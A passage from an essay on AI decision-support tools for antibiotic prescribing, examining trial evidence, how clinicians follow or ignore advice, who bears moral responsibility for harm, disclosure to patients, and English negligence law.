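Clinicians followed advice against switching, which fits what they said in the interviews. They described a cautious culture around antibiotics, and a prescriber who fears blame already has a reason to wait. Advice to wait adds support for that more comfortable choice, but a prescriber who follows advice to switch takes on a visible risk.

This could make an accurate system counterproductive. In an invented example, 40 patients are ready for tablets, and doctors working alone would switch 30 of them on time. The system is right about four in five of these patients, whether or not their doctors are. It therefore correctly advises switching for 8 of the 10 patients whose doctors would have delayed, and wrongly advises waiting for 6 of the other 30. If doctors follow half of the advice to wait but only an eighth of the advice to switch, three patients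 stay on the drip unnecessarily and one comes off it sooner. The number of timely switches falls from 30 to 28.

In this example, the system speeds up switching only if doctors are more than three quarters as likely to follow advice to switch as advice to wait. The example leaves out patients who are not ready to switch, and the same caution would protect some of them from switching too early. But hospitals want this software mainly because patients switch too late, and a system that encouraged waiting would delay them further.

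In the old intensive care records, Bolton and colleagues found that by the fourth day the model classed almost all patients as suitable for tablets on their vital signs, particularly in its short version and at the lenient cut-off. So a hospital could install a system that often recommends switching, and doctors could still delay the switch more often if they were selective about which advice they took. The system might also counteract reviews by senior doctors, microbiologists and stewardship teams, which Ross and colleagues note typically move prescribing towards tablets.

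Trials on real wards give some reason for optimism. The notices in Nijmegen and the prompts that Gohil and colleagues tested in INSPIRE both recommended the less comfortable choice, and prescribing shifted toward it. The systematic review *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* includes a study in which AI systems brought forward the move to narrower treatment by 24 hours. But the Nijmegen and INSPIRE hospitals combined their software with teaching or feedback from colleagues. Advice against caution may need that support even if advice to wait does not.

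A hospital can check for this problem fairly easily by counting separately how often prescribers follow each kind of advice. A single acceptance rate would hide it, because a rate of 80% could come mostly from prescribers agreeing to leave patients on the drip.

### Explanations that few people opened

Clinicians opened the AI's explanations on only 9% of the occasions when they could have, or roughly 23 times across about 252 decisions made using the system. Just over half of the 42 participants opened an explanation at least once, so most of those who did probably did so only once. Clinicians opened the guideline program's explanations even less often.

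This behaviour may be reasonable. Opening an explanation took about a quarter of the time spent on a case, which is a lot for advice the clinician already agrees with. Participants said they felt reassured when the system agreed with them and looked further when it didn't. If clinicians open explanations mainly when something seems wrong, a low rate of opening them could mean that little seemed wrong.

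This habit works worst when the prescriber and the system are both mistaken. In the case of the man with pneumonia who had vomited overnight, the junior doctor thought he was ready for tablets and the software also recommended them, so she had no reason to open an explanation that might have shown her that the software had no information about vomiting. An explanation page is therefore a poor safeguard against errors like this. A limitation important enough to change the decision should be on the same screen as the recommendation.

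Clicking on the Imperial explanations more often would not necessarily help, because a doctor cannot check much of what they show. The participants said that clinical evidence that the system works would do more to earn their trust, and a hospital can examine that evidence once on behalf of everyone. The team expects explanations to play only a minor role at the point of care.

### A perfect score for a guideline chatbot

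Some newer systems use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and link each answer to a source that the clinician can read. Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, tested one that searches a hospital's own antibiotic guidelines and summarises the relevant parts. They randomly assigned 45 prescribers at a large London teaching hospital to three groups of 15, which worked through simulated cases using different tools:

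| Tool | Accurate prescriptions |
|---|---|
| The hospital's guidelines as PDF files | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| The existing Eolas app, which organises the same guidelines by body system | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Ask Eolas, the language model | 15 of 15 (100%) |

Waldock and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons with Ask Eolas. Applying the test they name, Fisher's exact test, to these counts gives p-values of about 0.002 against the PDF files and 0.017 against the app. Both differences are still statistically significant, but the evidence for them is weaker than reported.

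"Accurate" here means that the drug, route, dose and duration all matched the hospital's guidelines and that the prescriber had considered local resistance. Nine days of treatment instead of ten counted as a failure. Most errors with the PDF files were in the dose or duration, where people had misread flowcharts or nested text. A search tool can plausibly prevent such misreadings. The guidelines covered all the cases, so the result is little evidence about patients who need something the guidelines do not recommend.

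The study also did not test whether prescribers would notice a wrong answer from the tool, since no prescription in the Ask Eolas group contained an error. The team tried to limit the tool's influence by having clinicians make their own decision before they saw its recommendation. In the other two groups, six to eight of every 15 prescriptions were wrong. If the clinicians using Ask Eolas were about as good unaided, six to eight of them must have changed a wrong first answer to the tool's right one. Switching was sensible, but the same willingness to switch would have led to mistakes if the tool had been wrong.

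A run of 15 correct prescriptions is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 20%. According to EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise*, another chatbot restricted to hospital guidelines was accurate in routine cases but made clinically relevant errors. Its evaluators did not consider it safe for routine use.

Participants in the London study used the links to the guidelines, and one said that a link "helped me trust the answer". A linked paragraph is easier to check than a neural network's explanation of its own output. But the link is a safeguard only if people read the paragraph, and greater trust could lead them to stop reading it.

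Eolas Medical, the company that makes the app, presents the study's results in its marketing, on its *AI in Healthcare* page. Waldock and colleagues say the app is in use in about 80% of English hospitals. The researcher who administered the usability and workload scales was independent of the development team. However, the study recruited participants through emails to app users, and Waldock and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be a best case among motivated people.

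The team's earlier account of its work is also hard to reconcile with the paper. In a symposium abstract from October 2025, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues described 60 clinicians, 100 scenarios and a version of Ask Eolas that displayed confidence scores. The 2026 paper reports 45 clinicians and suggests that the system would have benefited from confidence scores. These may be different studies or different versions, but a hospital considering buying the product should ask about the differences.

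### Better plans and similar outcomes in Kenya

A much larger trial tested a language model with real patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It read the notes as the officer typed them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officer could accept, change or ignore.

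Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

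The raw rates slightly favour the control group while the adjusted result favours the tool, probably because the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool varied widely between clinics. At one clinic it was 329 of 353 patients, and at another it was 90 of 675. If failures were more common at the clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

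A panel of family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. This is good evidence that the tool improved officers' notes, but weaker evidence that it improved their thinking, because they could copy its suggestions into the notes. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

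In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, points out that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves, which may help explain why better plans did not lead to clearly better outcomes. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A trial of software for the switch would have the same problem, since most patients recover whether they switch on Tuesday or Thursday. Days on the drip would be a more sensitive measure than deaths or readmissions.

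### Too little reliance, and what users may forget

The Kenyan trial also provides some of the best evidence on how clinicians handle advice during real work. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. It rated the tool's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their handling of it clinically justified in only 284.

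The remaining 716 decisions were unjustified. At most 195 of them could have come from following the tool's advice fully, so in at least 521 the officer had set aside some or all of it. Full acceptance of unsafe advice can explain at most 42 cases. For red signals, ignoring good advice was a much more common problem than believing bad advice.

That doesn't rule out automation bias. An officer who sees a green signal may stop looking for a mistake, and a review of red signals cannot detect that.

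Clinicians also differ in whether they use a tool at all. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that officers in the same network used an AI tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. By the last month, use ranged from about 41% at one clinic to 81% at another. When use varies this much, a patient's protection from a missed diagnosis depends partly on which clinic they go to.

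Regular users may gradually lose the skill they need to check the tool. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a 2025 multicentre observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined whether endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. An observational study cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Finding a polyp on a video is also a different skill from judging whether tablets are enough to treat a patient.

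Doctors might first lose the habit of checking which patients are ready for the switch. A doctor who gets a list of ready patients every morning may stop asking about the others, and nobody would notice until the list failed to arrive. The Imperial experiment could not detect this because each clinician used the system for only a handful of cases. A hospital could measure it by withdrawing the software from some wards for a few weeks after a year of use, and comparing how quickly their doctors switched patients with how quickly they did so before the software was introduced.

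### A Taiwanese trial that reported fewer deaths

One randomised trial of AI advice on antibiotics does report a difference in deaths. In *Implementing an AI-enhanced clinical decision support system for Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied infections with a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Laboratories often identify bacteria by mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of their molecules. The AI used the same measurements to predict, a day before the usual test results, which drugs would work.

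The trial involved 400 health professionals and 1,600 infections. Within 14 days, 92 of 800 patients (11.5%) died in the group with the system and 121 of 800 (15.1%) in the group without it (p = 0.03). The professionals with the system were also more confident in their prescriptions. If the result is right, the system prevented about one death for every 28 patients, which would be a remarkable benefit.

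The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Testing a new AI tool to improve antibiotic prescriptions* (2024), lists prescribers' confidence as the main outcome, followed by outcomes such as satisfaction and efficiency, all measured by questionnaire. It does not list deaths. Researchers register outcomes in advance so that they cannot pick out the favourable ones later. A result on deaths therefore deserves less weight than a result on a listed outcome.

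The registry entry also describes randomly assigning professionals, whereas the published summary describes randomly assigning infections. If professionals were assigned, each treated about four of the patients, and patients of the same doctor tend to have somewhat similar outcomes. Accounting for even a modest similarity could raise the p-value above 0.05. The number of patients is also surprisingly high for the single hospital and six months of enrolment listed in the registry, since it implies nearly nine infections a day with one fairly uncommon bacterium.

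The reported benefit is still plausible, because this system gives prescribers new information, a prediction of resistance, when the patient may be on a drug that doesn't work. The Imperial model mostly reprocesses vital signs that the doctor can already see, and AI Consult worked from what the officer had typed. The prescriber can't check the prediction at the bedside, but the laboratory's result arrives a day later, so a hospital could count how often the system had been wrong and identify which patients had received the wrong drug because of it.

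## Whom doctors blame: interviews in Singapore

Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, asked 30 doctors at a public hospital in Singapore about an invented case in which following an AI system's advice harmed a patient. Most said the doctor should be liable. The case is a good test of the main views about moral responsibility, because a surgeon, a hospital and a software company could each have done something to prevent the harm.

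### A surgeon, a tourist and a local database

The interviews took place at Tan Tock Seng Hospital between October 2022 and January 2023. Half of the doctors were specialists. Almost all had used the hospital's antibiotic software, which applies fixed rules, but 20 had no prior knowledge of AI systems that do the same job.

The interviewers told the doctors about Max, a surgeon whose hospital has introduced an AI system trained on data from the hospital's own past inpatients. Max operates on the bowel of a 65-year-old tourist from South India. Two days later she has a fever, chills and pain around the wound. He sends her blood to the laboratory and asks the system which antibiotic to start while he waits for the results. It recommends a narrow-spectrum drug. Max thinks a broad-spectrum drug would cover the infection better, but he worries about resistance and follows the recommendation. The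 laboratory then finds a bacterium that is common in India, uncommon in Singapore and resistant to the drug he chose, and the patient gets worse.

The doctors heard this story in stages. After the opening, the interviewers asked whether Max should prescribe what the system recommended, and then whether the source of its data was a concern. Fourteen doctors saw the problem only after that prompt, and six never addressed it. So at most ten of the 30 raised it unprompted.

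Fifteen doctors preferred the broad drug and ten would have followed the system. The others wanted more information about the patient. Some who chose the broad drug distrusted a system with only local data, while others, especially those whose patients have weak immune systems, thought playing safe was in the patient's interest. The paper quotes the same participant in support of both choices. That may be a labelling error, or the doctor may have thought Max's patient needed different treatment from the doctor's own patients.

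The interviewers also asked whether Max should be liable for the patient's deterioration. Twenty-two doctors (73%) held the doctor liable as the final decision-maker. "You can't blame a machine," one said. Only one held the hospital liable, because Max had followed its policy. A few others hesitated to name anyone, and one doctor wanted to know who had introduced the system and how well they had tested it.

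Twenty doctors had not raised the data problem unprompted, and 22 held Max, the doctor, liable, so at least 12 were in both groups. The doctors in both groups held Max liable for a harm whose cause they had overlooked earlier in the same interview.

The framing of the question probably influenced the answers, since the interviewers asked about Max and not about the company or the hospital. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 204 cancer doctors who could evidently name more than one party, found that 91% thought developers should be responsible for medico-legal problems with AI, while 47% named physicians and 43% named hospitals. The Singapore doctors accepted liability on a doctor's behalf, but they may not have excused everyone else. Answers may also vary by country, as *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*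 found that doctors in Singapore mostly accepted such tools while doctors in India were sceptical.

### Blaming the person who decides

There is a serious argument for the majority view that Max is responsible. He has examined the patient, he can refuse the recommendation, and she gets the drug because he orders it. Huang and colleagues add that software is not a moral agent with free will, so responsibility has to fall on a human. If doctors could pass responsibility to software, they would have less reason to check its advice. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports a similar view among German trainees in general practice, who regarded responsibility as inseparable from the doctor's role, though some thought that AI recommendations could subtly change how responsible they felt.

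The fact that a machine can't take blame doesn't mean Max must, because other people chose the data, tested the system and put it on the ward. Being able to refuse advice also helps little if a doctor doesn't know when to do so. Two thirds of the interviewed doctors did not see the problem for themselves, even though they had no sick patient waiting. If a typical doctor would have done the same as Max, blaming him alone looks like punishing bad luck. A colleague who accepted the same advice just as uncritically for a local patient would face no blame.

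A defender of the majority view can answer that Max made a mistake even if many doctors would have made it too. Resistance varies between countries, so a doctor treating a serious infection should consider where the patient has come from, with or without software. Max also had doubts of his own about the narrow drug. This seems right, but it makes him responsible only for failing to ask whether local experience applied to this patient, and he did not cause the lack of a warning on the screen. It is also uncertain how much harm his omission did, because Huang and colleagues leave open whether the broad drug would have worked.

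### Harm that nobody could foresee

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold the maker or the user responsible for what a machine does, because they can predict and control it. When a machine works out its own rules from data, neither may be able to predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame, in which case nobody is responsible for any harm it causes.

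Max's case fits part of this description, since neither he nor the developers wrote the rule that led to the narrow drug. But even without knowing the rule, anyone who knew that the system had learned from a Singapore hospital's patients could predict trouble with bacteria that the hospital rarely sees. The hospital and the company that built the system both knew which patients it had learned from.

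A better example of a responsibility gap would be a system for the intravenous-to-oral switch that has passed careful tests. A pattern in one woman's blood pressure, which nobody had thought to examine, leads it to recommend tablets when she needs the drip. Her doctor sees nothing wrong, and she deteriorates. Plausibly, nobody deserves blame for this.

Harm without a culprit may be less alarming than it sounds, because it already happens with medicines. Kempt and Nagel (2021) discuss the comparison between AI systems and medicines in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Doctors sometimes use medicines without fully understanding how they work and despite a considerable risk of side effects. When a patient has an unforeseeable reaction, people do not usually look for a culprit, and there can be rules for compensation. Kempt and Nagel think the comparison leaves a problem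 unsolved, because a doctor cannot tell from a system's good record what to do when she disagrees with it about one patient.

The gap also tends to close after the first case, because once the hospital knows what happened to this woman, it can foresee the next such error, at least if someone has the job of looking for it. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, recommend "forward-looking" responsibilities, duties that people take on before anything goes wrong, such as checking whether a system is becoming less accurate and whether its input data are of reasonable quality.

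They suggest educating doctors to take on these duties, but doctors may not be able to fulfil them. In the survey of cancer doctors, 156 of the 204 agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 57 felt confident they could tell how representative a model's data were. So at least 99 accepted this duty without feeling confident in a skill it requires.

### Blame for the nearest human

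The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related injustice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a partly automated system, the human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to medicine. Their term comes from the heat sink, a part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton, who is head of clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest. They argue that the usual design is morally unfair to clinicians, which is a separate question from how courts treat them. The software recommends something, and the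 clinician accepts or replaces it. She has no part in how the software reaches its recommendation, but she has the extra work of monitoring it and answers for the result. Max's situation is almost the same as that of the doctor in one of their examples, who may not know that a diabetes system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

They also say that clinicians involved in a serious error often feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault, and that some go on to suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the error can help them recover, but they can learn little if nobody can explain why the AI system gave its advice.

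The comparison with self-driving cars, which Lawton and colleagues also use, suggests an objection. They mention Tesla collisions in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Max had much longer, and could have considered where his patient lived, telephoned an infection specialist or ordered the other drug. Doctors routinely answer for decisions based on laboratory tests and medicines that other people made, and most of the doctors interviewed in Singapore accepted that they should.

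That acceptance is weak evidence of fairness. One doctor who placed the liability on the prescriber added, "It's not ideal but that's the way it is." Although Max had time to check the advice, the screen didn't show what needed checking. It seems unfair to blame him for the missing warning, but its absence doesn't excuse him from thinking about his own patient.

Unfair blame can also change how doctors prescribe. Huang and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may explain why half of their participants rejected the narrow drug. The interviews can't establish this, because the drug was already a doubtful choice for a visitor from India. But Max accepted it partly because he was worried about resistance, as stewardship teams want doctors to be. If doctors who act on that worry take all the blame when a patient gets worse, others will learn to prescribe broad-spectrum drugs.

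Lawton and colleagues propose that systems show the likely results of each option instead of recommending one. Max's screen could have given each drug's estimated chance of working and noted that few of the past patients had come from abroad. He would still have been liable for his choice, as Lawton and colleagues concede, but he would have understood it much better.

### Dividing responsibility by role

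Another approach is to assign responsibility according to what each party could know and control. One doctor in Singapore said they would be satisfied with the software if the hospital's own infectious disease physicians had designed it, trusting those physicians to have considered the right variables. A hospital that puts a system on its wards invites this trust, so it takes on some responsibility for whether the trust is justified. In *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a physician similarly suggested that companies should share responsibility when a doctor's report includes findings from their software.

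On this view, the blame in Max's case depends on facts the story leaves unclear. The table gives four invented versions of the case, and in all four the patient gets the same drug and has the same outcome.

| What happened beforehand | Who deserves most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the system was unreliable for visitors from abroad and did not tell the hospital | The developer |
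| The developer told the hospital, but the hospital did not tell its doctors | The managers who approved the system |
| The screen warned doctors not to rely on the system for recent arrivals, and Max ignored the warning | Max |
| The resistant strain was new everywhere, and nobody had reason to expect it | Nobody, though the hospital still owes the patient an explanation |

Critics worry that if responsibility is shared, nobody may end up being held responsible. The developer can say doctors make the final decision, the hospital can say it bought an approved product, and the doctor can say the hospital told her to use it. A patient who asks what went wrong could be sent from one to the next, whereas the majority view at least identifies someone who is responsible.

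Leaving the roles vague does create this danger, but one person's responsibility does not shrink just because others share it. If the developer hid the problem and Max also ignored an obvious sign of it, both can be fully to blame for what they did. The patient still needs one person to answer her questions, and that person may be as blameless as the consultant in the earlier pneumonia case. The cost of compensation is easier to divide than blame. *Accidental injustice*, a law article about England and Wales, argues that reformers should consider risk pooling, in which the parties contribute to a common fund for injured patients.

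### Why a system cannot answer as a colleague can

Doctors already know how to handle advice that might be wrong, because they ask each other for second opinions. Kempt and Nagel ask whether software could give a second opinion in place of a colleague. Two doctors with similar expertise and the same evidence are peers, so neither has a general reason to think her own judgement better. If a colleague disagrees, the doctor in charge should become less confident. She may still reject the colleague's view, but she needs a justification, which she normally finds by discussing the case.

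Suppose Max had consulted an infection specialist who recommended the narrow drug. He could have asked her whether she had considered that the patient lived in India. She might have changed her mind or explained why it made no difference. If the patient then got worse, the hospital could have asked her to account for her advice.

Max cannot have this discussion with the system, because its output depends on statistical associations in past data, which his arguments do not affect. Some tools show which inputs most affected the output, but Kempt and Nagel point out that the doctor has to interpret this display using her own assumptions, so the reasons are partly hers. They compare the system to a colleague who gives a contrary opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. Even if he had an excellent record, the doctor in charge should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can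 no longer defend it or take responsibility for it.

They conclude that a system's disagreement puts the doctor in a difficult position, since she can neither argue with it nor properly justify rejecting it. That is too strong in Max's case. The system's data came from a different population, so he had a good reason to reject its advice without knowing how the system had produced it. Doctors similarly discount a laboratory result when they learn that the sample was contaminated. A doctor who disagrees should have to record a reason that concerns the patient or the known limits of the system, but she should not have to refute the calculation. Her position is harder when she has only a feeling that the advice is wrong.

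Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes her own diagnosis first, then goes ahead if the system agrees or consults another doctor if it contradicts her. If the rule were extended from diagnosis to treatment, Max would have had to consult a colleague because he preferred the broad drug, and the colleague might well have thought of India. The rule would not have helped a surgeon who had chosen the narrow drug himself, because the system would have agreed and he could have gone ahead without consulting anyone.

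Jongsma and Sand raise this as a general problem. A doctor and a system can agree for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong, so agreement needs a justification as well. But if every agreement also required another doctor, the software would create work instead of saving it, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule. The best defence of the rule is the practical one that specialists have limited time and a disagreement is a visible sign that a case may need it. A hospital that relied on this defence would also have to check a sample of the agreements.

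Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, expect that some doctors will look at the system's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that every disagreement must be settled in favour of either the doctor or the AI. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, who has heard the patient's fears about bleeding, prefers to monitor the clot. The doctor might choose a short course of treatment to take both views into account. Consulting another doctor could cause a harmful delay or just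 add a third opinion.

Max could also have compromised by starting the broad drug and changing to a narrower one if the blood culture allowed it. Compromise is less attractive for the intravenous-to-oral switch. If the system recommends tablets today and the doctor would prefer to wait, the obvious middle course is to review the patient tomorrow, which is how patients end up switching late. Pozzi and colleagues advise against a single standard procedure for all disagreements. That seems right for unusual cases, but a junior doctor at night probably needs a default, such as whom to call and when.

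Lawton and colleagues expect that language models could explain their recommendations to doctors much as a member of the clinical team would. If Max told one that his patient came from India, it might change its recommendation and give a sensible reason. This would restore some of the discussion he could have with a colleague, although the stated reason might not be what produced the recommendation. The system would still not be accountable, because the specialist in the earlier example can be made to explain her mistake, and can regret it, whereas the company or the hospital would have to answer for the software.

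### What to tell the patient

Huang and colleagues asked the doctors what Max should do if his patient refused the recommended drug for fear of side effects. Many would have tried to persuade her to take it, and only ten suggested looking for an alternative. The researchers did not ask whether Max should tell her that a system had advised him.

Persuasion can be respectful, as when one doctor wanted to find out what the patient feared and whether anyone could address it. But Huang and colleagues worry that AI could strengthen paternalism if doctors present its choice as the more precise treatment. If Max tells his patient that the computer selected this drug for her, he is using its authority to win the argument. He should then also explain its limits to her, including that it was trained on data from patients in Singapore.

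Whether doctors should mention such systems routinely is more controversial. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, considers four arguments that they must, and rejects them all:

- **Risk.** These systems can make errors that doctors miss, so patients should have the chance to opt out. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix an unsafe system, limit its role or stop using it, and that asking for the patient's permission shifts the responsibility to her.
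- **Rights.** Patients may have reasonable worries about what AI will do to society. He replies that the same argument would let them refuse any healthcare practice with debatable social effects, and that hospitals could not afford to run a parallel service without AI.
- **Relevance to consent.** Some patients would decide differently if they knew. He replies that doctors do not list the lectures, journals and past patients that influence them, and that some patients would also change their decision because of a prejudice against the doctor.
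- **Autonomy.** A system may contain value judgements that the patient does not share, such as preferring a longer life to a more comfortable one. He replies that the doctor can still discuss the options with her, provided the doctor knows which values the system contains.

Hatherley also warns that disclosure could protect everyone except the patient, because hospitals and developers might treat it as proof that they had been careful. Max's case supports this warning. If the hospital knew that the system was unreliable for visitors, a rule against using it on the tourist would have been much better than telling her about it.

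His reply about autonomy is less convincing, because a prescriber may not know which values are built into a system, such as TREAT's weighting of resistance. If a patient is given a drug that is less likely to cure her in order to protect other people, she has good reason to want to know this, whether the advice came from software or a committee. The trade-off matters more to her than whether a computer was involved.

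Others favour selective disclosure. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors do not usually discuss older decision-support tools with patients, even though these affect treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they think disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients or erode trust, although patients generally want to know when AI influences their care. The legal scholar Sara Gerke, in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), similarly argues for "proportionate transparency".

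In a short conversation, Max could have told the tourist that the hospital's advice was based mainly on local patients, and asked whether she had recently been in hospital or taken antibiotics in India. Her answers might have given him a reason to choose a different drug.

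## Liability when advice is followed or ignored

To win compensation for negligence in England, a patient must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and harmed her as a result. Hospitals owe their patients a duty of care almost automatically, so most disputes are about breach and causation. Software that advises on the switch can affect both, and the company that made it is another possible defendant.

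### One patient and four outcomes

Suppose Joan, who is 70, is on her third day of intravenous antibiotics for pneumonia, and the hospital's software recommends switching to tablets. Her doctor can follow the advice or ignore it. The advice is right if she would do at least as well on tablets, and wrong if she still needs the drip.

| Doctor and advice | What happens to Joan | Whom she could sue, and why | What she would have to prove |
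|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | She recovers on tablets | Nobody, because she has suffered no harm | Not applicable |
| Follows wrong advice | Her pneumonia worsens and she goes to intensive care | The hospital, for its doctor's negligence or its own; the maker, for careless design or a defective product | That the switch was negligent or the product defective, and that she would probably have avoided intensive care on the drip |
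| Ignores right advice | She stays on the drip for two more days and gets a bloodstream infection from the line | The hospital, for its doctor's negligence or for the way it ran the alerts | That keeping her on the drip was negligent, and that the infection began after the line should have come out |
| Ignores wrong advice | She recovers on the drip | Nobody, because she has suffered no harm | Not applicable |

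A claim can arise only when a doctor follows bad advice or ignores good advice. If doctors always catch a system's bad advice, no patient has a reason to sue, and the hospital may never learn how bad the advice was. The number of claims is therefore a poor measure of whether a system is safe.

### How an English court judges the doctor

English judges start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat?* (2023) describes the test as whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. That body can be a minority. If some responsible doctors would have switched Joan on day three and others would have waited, her doctor was not negligent either way.

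In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided that a judge can find a doctor negligent even when experts support the doctor, if their opinion is not reasonable or responsible. According to isurv's summary of the case, the judges expected such findings to be exceptional.

The UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned a cardiologist's decision not to prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs. Neil McCulloch had gone into a Scottish hospital twice with chest pains. The cardiologist did not offer him the drugs because he was not in pain when she saw him and nobody had clearly diagnosed pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died the day after he went home. One expert said that doctors usually prescribe these drugs for pericarditis even without pain. Another saw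 no benefit in them without pain and pointed to the patient's stomach trouble. The trial judge found both views reasonable and logical, and the family lost. A disagreement over whether Joan was ready for tablets would probably end the same way.

The family's appeal was about what doctors must tell patients. If Joan's doctor considers both the drip and tablets reasonable, he must tell her about both and their risks. If he considers only the drip reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors would agree, he need not mention tablets, even if other responsible doctors would offer them. Ruck Keene (2023) points out in *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent* that the law is the same in England. If software recommended tablets, the doctor presumably still would not have to discuss them for that reason alone, since the test refers to medical opinion.

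Judges also assess the decision by what a competent doctor could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients became paralysed after disinfectant seeped into glass containers of anaesthetic through invisible cracks. Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the Court of Appeal found no negligence because doctors did not know of this danger when they gave the injections in 1947.

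This rule matters for decisions based on probabilities. If five in 100 patients like Joan get worse on tablets, switching all 100 may still be the best policy, even though the doctor will look wrong in five cases with hindsight. But "known at the time" includes what the doctor should have found out. In the earlier example of the man who had vomited overnight, a court could well expect the junior doctor to have known what was on the chart at the end of the bed.

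### When the doctor follows wrong advice

If Joan met the national criteria, her doctor has a good defence whether or not he looked at the software. If she had been vomiting and he didn't ask, the software's advice is unlikely to help him, because responsible doctors find out whether a patient can keep tablets down. Either way, the court would mainly want to know what other doctors would have done.

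This could change if many hospitals adopt such systems, because responsible doctors might come to accept the practice of following one within its stated limits. A judge could then ask, under *Bolitho*, what evidence supports the practice. For the machine-learning models of the switch, experts could point mainly to tests on old records and written cases, which may not be enough.

Asking the software is unlikely to protect a doctor from liability as well as asking a senior colleague would. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a premature baby received too much oxygen after a junior doctor put a catheter into the wrong blood vessel. The Court of Appeal found that the junior had met his duty by asking a more senior doctor to check. The senior doctor, who missed the error, also owed the baby a duty. Software owes no such duty, so a doctor who relies on it has not passed the question to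 anyone who can be held responsible for the result.

Causation may be harder for Joan to prove than breach. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after negligent treatment, but several other conditions common in premature babies could also have caused the loss. The House of Lords ordered a new trial on whether the negligence had caused or materially contributed to the injury. Pneumonia raises the same difficulty, since some patients get worse whatever their doctors do.

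Suppose four in 100 patients like Joan get worse on the drip, and seven in 100 get worse if they switch as early as she did. Of the seven, four would have got worse anyway. The probability that the switch caused her deterioration is therefore:

(7 − 4) / 7 = 43%

An English civil court requires a probability of more than 50% that the negligence caused the harm. On these figures alone, Joan loses even if the switch was plainly negligent. She would need to show that the early switch more than doubled the risk, or provide evidence about her own case, such as a record that she vomited up every tablet.

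Joan also can't claim for the lost chance of a better recovery. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a cancer diagnosis and cut the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him nothing, because he would probably not have survived even with a prompt diagnosis. Many American states allow claims for a lost chance, so Joan's prospects would depend partly on where she lived.

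### When the doctor ignores right advice

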